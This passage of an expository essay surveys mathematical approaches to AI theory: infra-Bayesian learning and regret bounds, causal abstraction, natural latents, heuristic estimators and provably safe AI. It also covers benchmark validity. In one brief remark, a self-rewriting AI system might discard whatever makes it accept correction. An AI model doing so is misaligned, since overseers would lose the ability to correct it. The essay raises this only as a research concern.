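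Demski, who worked at MIRI, rejected that argument on the institute's behalf. He said that MIRI saw rationality as more like fitness than momentum. Fitness is a rough abstraction, but biologists still needed the theory of evolution, and he thought AI researchers needed a comparable theory of rationality. He also disagreed that the programme was about perfect reasoners. Its researchers had started with the perfect reasoners of decision theory and were trying to make them more realistic, and logical induction describes how a reasoner with limited resources improves. This is a good defence of the programme's aims, although logical induction still requires far too much computation to use.

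MIRI's stated reason for giving up the programme was mainly lack of time. In 2018 it announced new lines of research, most of which it kept private, and at the end of 2020 it reported that these had largely failed. In January 2024 it prioritised policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough. The agent foundations team left later that year to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally backed the team, had become pessimistic about getting significant results before AI became too capable.

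A decision made for this reason is weak evidence about whether a simple theory exists, since a theory that takes fifty years to find would have been as useless to MIRI as no theory at all. It does count against such a theory being easy to find, though only a small group was looking.

Wyeth thinks AI safety researchers should mostly aim for something narrower than a general theory of minds. Theorists can already describe self-improving agents with mathematical guarantees, but such agents are impractical, and people would find it hard to interpret what the agents had learned. He recommends questions such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it, and says nearly all the established research programmes he knows of already focus on particular questions relevant to safety. Benson-Tilsen doubts anyone can answer these questions separately. A system that can rewrite itself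 may discard whatever makes it accept correction, so he thinks we first need to know which features of a mind last. Some researchers are still working on the general theory, and LessWrong's index *Agent foundations* lists the July 2026 announcement of a new group, AIXI Labs.

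## What would make AI a mathematically grounded science?

A mathematical science of AI would need a theory of agents that can't model their surroundings exactly, since no real agent can. It would also need mathematics that connects descriptions of the same system at different levels, ways of reasoning about trained networks that give more assurance than testing but less than proof, and better measuring instruments. Researchers have begun work on all four.

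### Agents that can't model their world

Kosoy's own attempt at a general theory is the learning-theoretic agenda. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she starts from AIXI and lists what AIXI leaves out as a model of a real agent. The best-developed part of the agenda is infra-Bayesianism, which she and Alexander Appel presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

A Bayesian learner's predictions come to match what it observes if it gave the true environment some positive probability at the start. Brittany Gelb argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that a real agent can't count on meeting this condition, because an agent embedded in its world can't work with a hypothesis that needs as much computation as that whole world.

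One of her examples is a learner who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, this learner gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next toss. But the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After 31 tosses the learner has seen 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of two-thirds just before a run of 32 tails. It makes much the same mistake at the start of every later run.

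An infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian uses one. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define an imprecise belief as a set Ψ of distributions that contains every mixture of its members (and is closed and not empty). The expected value of a reward *f* is the lowest value that any member gives it:

E_Ψ[*f*] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[*f*]

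The agent chooses the action that maximizes this number. A household robot, for example, might use ordinary probabilities for how objects move and a set of distributions for what people will do.

Gelb shows the difference with a betting game. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, who can predict both the answers and the player's bets, chooses which question to ask. The player can refuse to bet, or can bet and win $1.10 for a right answer or lose $1 for a wrong one. Bob is a Bayesian who expects to gain at least 5 cents a round, so he bets. But his bets would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid's set of distributions includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever she bets, she loses on average under some distribution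 in the set, so she refuses.

Bob could also avoid the loss if one of his hypotheses let Omega's question depend on his bet. Gelb considers this an odd view of cause and effect. It seems less odd when the opponent actually predicts the bets, but no learner can list every such possibility in advance.

An agent that represents its uncertainty as a set of distributions can reverse its choice when it learns something new. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. In the worst case, a bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and a bet on "red or yellow" with probability 1/3, so the agent chooses "black or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the agent updates each distribution separately, the worst-case probability is now 1/3 for red and zero for black, so the agent wants to switch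 to "red or yellow".

The infra-Bayesian update rule, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, prevents this. It gives each member of the set an extra number, which records the value of whatever the observation has ruled out. In this example, that value is what each bet would have won if the ball had been yellow. With the extra number included, the worst cases are still 2/3 and 1/3, so the agent keeps its bet.

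### Guarantees and their cost

Appel and Kosoy measure learning by regret. A model M assigns a set of distributions to each action, and the environment may pick any member of the set at each step, even to spite the learner. The regret after T steps is

T × (the best reward per step that M guarantees) − (the learner's expected total reward),

calculated for the worst environment that M allows.

Suppose one slot machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change unpredictably every round. An agent that considers only this model and plans for the worst case will stay with the second machine, because its probability of paying is always at least 0.4, even if the first keeps paying more often. But if the agent also considers a model in which the first machine's probability never falls below 0.6, and that model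 is true, then to have low regret it must win about 60% of rounds in the long run. An agent that plans for the worst case can therefore still learn, as long as the models it considers include one that guarantees a better result.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had derived upper and lower bounds on regret for some problems of this type, but Appel and Kosoy's bounds apply much more widely. The upper and lower bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to determine which classes of models are learnable with regret that grows as T raised to some power less than 1. The VC dimension similarly determines which classes are learnable in yes-or-no classification. The bounds also improve on earlier work for environments with finitely many states. Cutting the guaranteed average regret to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times as many under the earlier bound.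 However, the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can do as well.

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In their main test, one slot machine pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying machine also sometimes costs the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on being in a risky world and prepares for the worst. The Bayesians below always take the action with the highest expected reward:

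| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without having to guess the risk, but it earns less when the world is safe. The regret figures imply that each run had 100 rounds and that the trap took away 1,000 points on 1 per cent of pulls. In a typical safe world, the agent therefore used the worse machine 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian's failure also depends on an extreme mistake about the risk. Once she knows which machine usually gives the higher reward, its expected reward is 0.7 − 10*q*, where *q* is her probability that the world is risky. This is below the other machine's 0.3 whenever *q* is above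 4 per cent, so a Bayesian who gave the risk even a 5 per cent chance would start out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian.

Aryal and colleagues also tried a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. Their agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, as evidential decision theory recommends. It could do this because it evaluates whole policies, and its model specifies how the predictor responds to each. But the researchers supplied the complete model, so the agent had nothing to learn. Their program handles only problems with few hypotheses and no changing states, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

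Kosoy describes further obstacles that worst-case choice doesn't remove. Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors that lock behind it. In one world the left door leads to a charger and the right door to a pit, and in another they are swapped. No robot can do well in both worlds, so no regret guarantee can cover both. One proposal is to start with actions people already know are safe and let the robot discover further safe actions from there.

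Another obstacle is that an environment with a short description can still be slow to learn. For the junk-mail filter, each extra bit in a rule's description required about 14 more examples. But if a robot gets a reward only after typing the right 20-bit password, and learns only that a wrong one is wrong, it needs about half a million attempts on average. Each extra bit in the password doubles that number.

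Few people have worked on the agenda. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for money to hire a third researcher for her group, which consisted of her and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in a year. The appeal raised nothing. The group's current topics include how agents can learn which computations are worth running, a question that logical induction leaves open.

### Connecting levels of description

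A finished theory of agents would describe them by their beliefs and rewards, but a trained network is a long list of numbers. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain an information-processing system. We specify the problem it solves at the computational level, the representations and procedures it uses at the algorithmic level, and the physical parts that carry them out at the implementation level.

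For the network that adds on a 113-hour clock, the problem is clock addition, the algorithm is the trigonometric method, and the implementation is the network's weights and the chips that multiply them. A table of all the sums would solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Marr thought that the levels were fairly independent but that understanding a system requires all three. Abbas and colleagues report that researchers widely use his scheme but have no formal mathematical account of how an explanation at one level constrains explanations at another.

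Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to supply part of a mathematical grounding for AI. Researchers treat both an algorithm and a neural network as causal models and look for a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

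In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues turned this into an experiment on trained networks. Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third, and that a certain group of neurons holds the first sum. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record those neurons. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace those neurons' activity with the recording. If we are right, the network will output 12, which is 4 + 5 + 3. If the neurons hold only the first number, it will output 9, which is 4 + 2 + 3. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues used a related method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They found that it determines whether a price lies within a given range by checking the two limits separately.

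The weak point is the map between network and algorithm. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. They obtained perfect matches for language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Shah's twitching robot counts as a utility maximiser for a similar reason. Researchers therefore have to limit the map, for example to linear functions of the neurons' activity, and the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which limit is right.

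### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask which concepts two different minds are bound to share. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they consider agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. They look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other's, so that translation is possible.

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 20,000 times, and we divide the tosses into two halves. The bias has two properties:

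- it mediates between the halves, because once we know the bias, the first half tells us nothing more about the second;
- it is redundant, because either half alone is enough to estimate the bias, usually to within a percentage point.

A variable that both mediates and is redundant is a natural latent, and the bias is approximately one. If we combine the bias with the result of the first toss, the new variable still mediates, but it isn't redundant because we can't recover the first toss from the second half. A constant is redundant, since we always know its value, but it doesn't mediate.

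Suppose Alice describes the coin by its bias, while Bob uses some other variable that also makes the two halves independent. Suppose too that Alice can work out the bias exactly from either half alone. Once Bob's variable is known, the halves are independent, and a quantity that can be worked out from either of two independent halves can't vary. So Bob's variable determines the bias. In this example each half gives only an estimate of the bias, but the argument has an approximate version that covers such cases.

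Wentworth and Lorell prove that these conditions are sufficient to guarantee translation and, without further assumptions, necessary. They also argue that concepts of this kind can survive a change of theory. Temperature may be an example, since we can measure it in either half of a container of gas, and physicists kept the concept when they stopped thinking of heat as a fluid.

For AI, the hope is that if people and a network predict the same things, some human concepts must be present in the network in some form. The theorem doesn't show how to find them, and *Natural Latents* calls its conditions only a first step. The conditions also require both agents to agree about the observations and how to divide them into parts. Many concepts may not meet the conditions. We can estimate a coin's bias from half the tosses, but we may not be able to tell from half the facts about a court case whether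 the verdict was fair.

### Between testing and proof

Even when engineers know roughly how a network works, proving something about it can be very hard because small errors accumulate. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 effects, each moving the output up or down by 0.01. A proof has to allow for all of them acting in the same direction, which would move the output by 100. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1. Jason Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024 when proving accuracy guarantees for small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Their shorter proofs relied on a better understanding of the network, but the accumulated errors made the method hard to extend.

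Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation in Berkeley, proposed in 2022 to make the second kind of reasoning exact. They are looking for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would treat quantities as independent until an argument shows how they are related. Unlike the conclusion of a valid proof, the estimate can change when someone supplies another argument.

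For example, if two water-level sensors on a dam each fail on one day in 1,000, the first estimate is that both fail on one day in a million. Then an engineer points out that they share a power supply, which fails on one day in 5,000. This raises the estimate to slightly more than one day in 5,000, about 200 times as high.

Such estimates would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in tests. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce particular rare outputs. Extrapolating from the networks' internal activity worked better than sampling inputs at random, but searching for inputs that cause the rare outputs worked better still. These results modestly support reasoning from a network's internals.

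The 2022 paper lists properties that a heuristic estimator should have but doesn't give an algorithm with all of them. The approach is also inherently risky, because the estimator assumes independence wherever nobody has supplied an argument against it. In the dam example, this makes the dam look 200 times safer than it is until someone takes the power supply into account.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets a higher standard. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, had already suggested basing numerical guarantees on Bayesian probabilities in *Towards Quantitative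 Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (2023). A guarantee could then be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose the water behind a dam must never rise above 100 metres. According to the world model, it rises by at most 2 metres an hour when the gates are closed and falls when they are open. A controller checks the level every hour and opens the gates if it is above 95 metres. Under these assumptions, the water can never rise above 97 metres, and a program can check the proof. But if a storm raises the water by 6 metres in an hour, the level can reach 101 metres. The error is then in the world model, and the proof is still valid. The specification could be wrong too, since it only limits the level behind the dam, and opening the gates could flood a village downstream.

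Critics object that the hard part is producing the world model and the specification. Engineers know a lot about how water behaves, but nobody has a model of how millions of people would react to a chatbot. Marklund and colleagues' argument that people can't supply enough information about their preferences applies to specifications too. Kosoy accepts a version of this point about her own programme. She says a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in its assumptions, and compares a proof with a bad assumption to a secure login system whose user chooses her birthday as the password. She still thinks a proof is much better than a chain of informal steps, each of which could hide an assumption.

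That seems right for narrow systems. Engineers learn from a proof about the dam that they need to find out how fast the water can rise, and they know how to investigate that. For a general-purpose system, the assumptions could be as hard to check as the system itself. Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he uses proofs to understand how systems behave and isn't aiming for anything like provably safe AI.

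### Measuring the right thing

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures its intended concept. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in 1955 for concepts such as anxiety, which no single test defines. They argued that researchers can trust a test when its scores fit into a network of laws connecting the concept to other things, which is close to Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness. On this view, researchers test the theory and the instrument together, so when a prediction fails, either could be wrong.

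A label can easily hide the lack of such laws. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt on factor analysis, the method behind the general factor in intelligence tests. Everitt warned that investigators name a factor and then treat it as something real beyond the data. If verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common, he said, the term is only shorthand for the correlations between them. But he thought such variables could be very helpful to a scientist who already has a theory that uses them.

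In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a practical check. Two tests of the same ability should agree even if they use different methods, and they should agree more than tests of different abilities that share a method. Suppose researchers test many language models on arithmetic and reading, each with a multiple-choice test and an open-question test. If scores on the two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.4, but scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.8, the multiple-choice tests may mostly measure skill at multiple choice.

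This check is harder to apply to AI than to people because larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on tests of unrelated abilities can be highly correlated. Comparing models of similar overall strength would help, as would altering one ability in a single model and seeing which scores change. The tests of understanding that gave conflicting results would be good candidates for this check, since researchers designed them to measure nearly the same thing.

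Researchers often seem to skip much simpler checks. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare results. Nguyen distinguishes between getting similar numbers when researchers repeat an experiment and reaching the same conclusion when they vary the set-up. AI research often does badly on the second, because which method comes out best can depend on the experimental settings.

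A general theory of intelligence would also need tests that work for very different systems. Abbas and colleagues consider this a major difficulty, since it is hard to design one task for a bee, a child and a language model, and people tend to choose measures that suit people. Physicists had a similar problem with temperature, because no single thermometer works for both liquid helium and molten steel. They built a single scale from thermometers with overlapping ranges. Researchers could try the same with intelligence tests, but they would first need evidence that neighbouring tests measure the same quantity.

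### Mathematics from machines

AI systems may soon do much of the mathematical work themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its models had produced. If machines can supply proofs in such numbers, finding the right definitions could plausibly become the main difficulty for a science of AI, though a large number of proofs isn't evidence that it will. Parts of the field had this difficulty before machines could prove much. *Deconfusion*, a short introduction to one aim of agent foundations, explains that researchers expect certain formal objects to be definable but haven't yet managed to define them.

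In the introduction to his *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Will Petillo says that asking whether a machine has "goals" or "understanding" lets everyone join the discussion, but that the lack of precision makes such questions intractable. A proof-writing machine can't start on such a question until someone chooses a definition. A program can then check the proofs, but, as Carnap saw, it can't check whether the definition captures what people meant. For example, counterexamples, not invalid proofs, led to the revisions of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation.

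Faster proofs could still help people choose between definitions, because theorems often reveal a definition's flaws. Eight years after Legg and Hutter proposed their score, Leike and Hutter showed how much it depends on the reference machine. A program that derived such consequences in a day could save researchers years of work on an unsuitable definition.

Some problems are already stated precisely enough to give to such a machine. Appel and Kosoy ask whether an algorithm that runs in polynomial time can keep regret proportional to √T, apart from factors that depend on the size of the environment. Every term in that question has an exact definition, and a proof either way would settle it. Nobody can yet give a machine an equally exact version of the question of whether a trained network has goals of its own.
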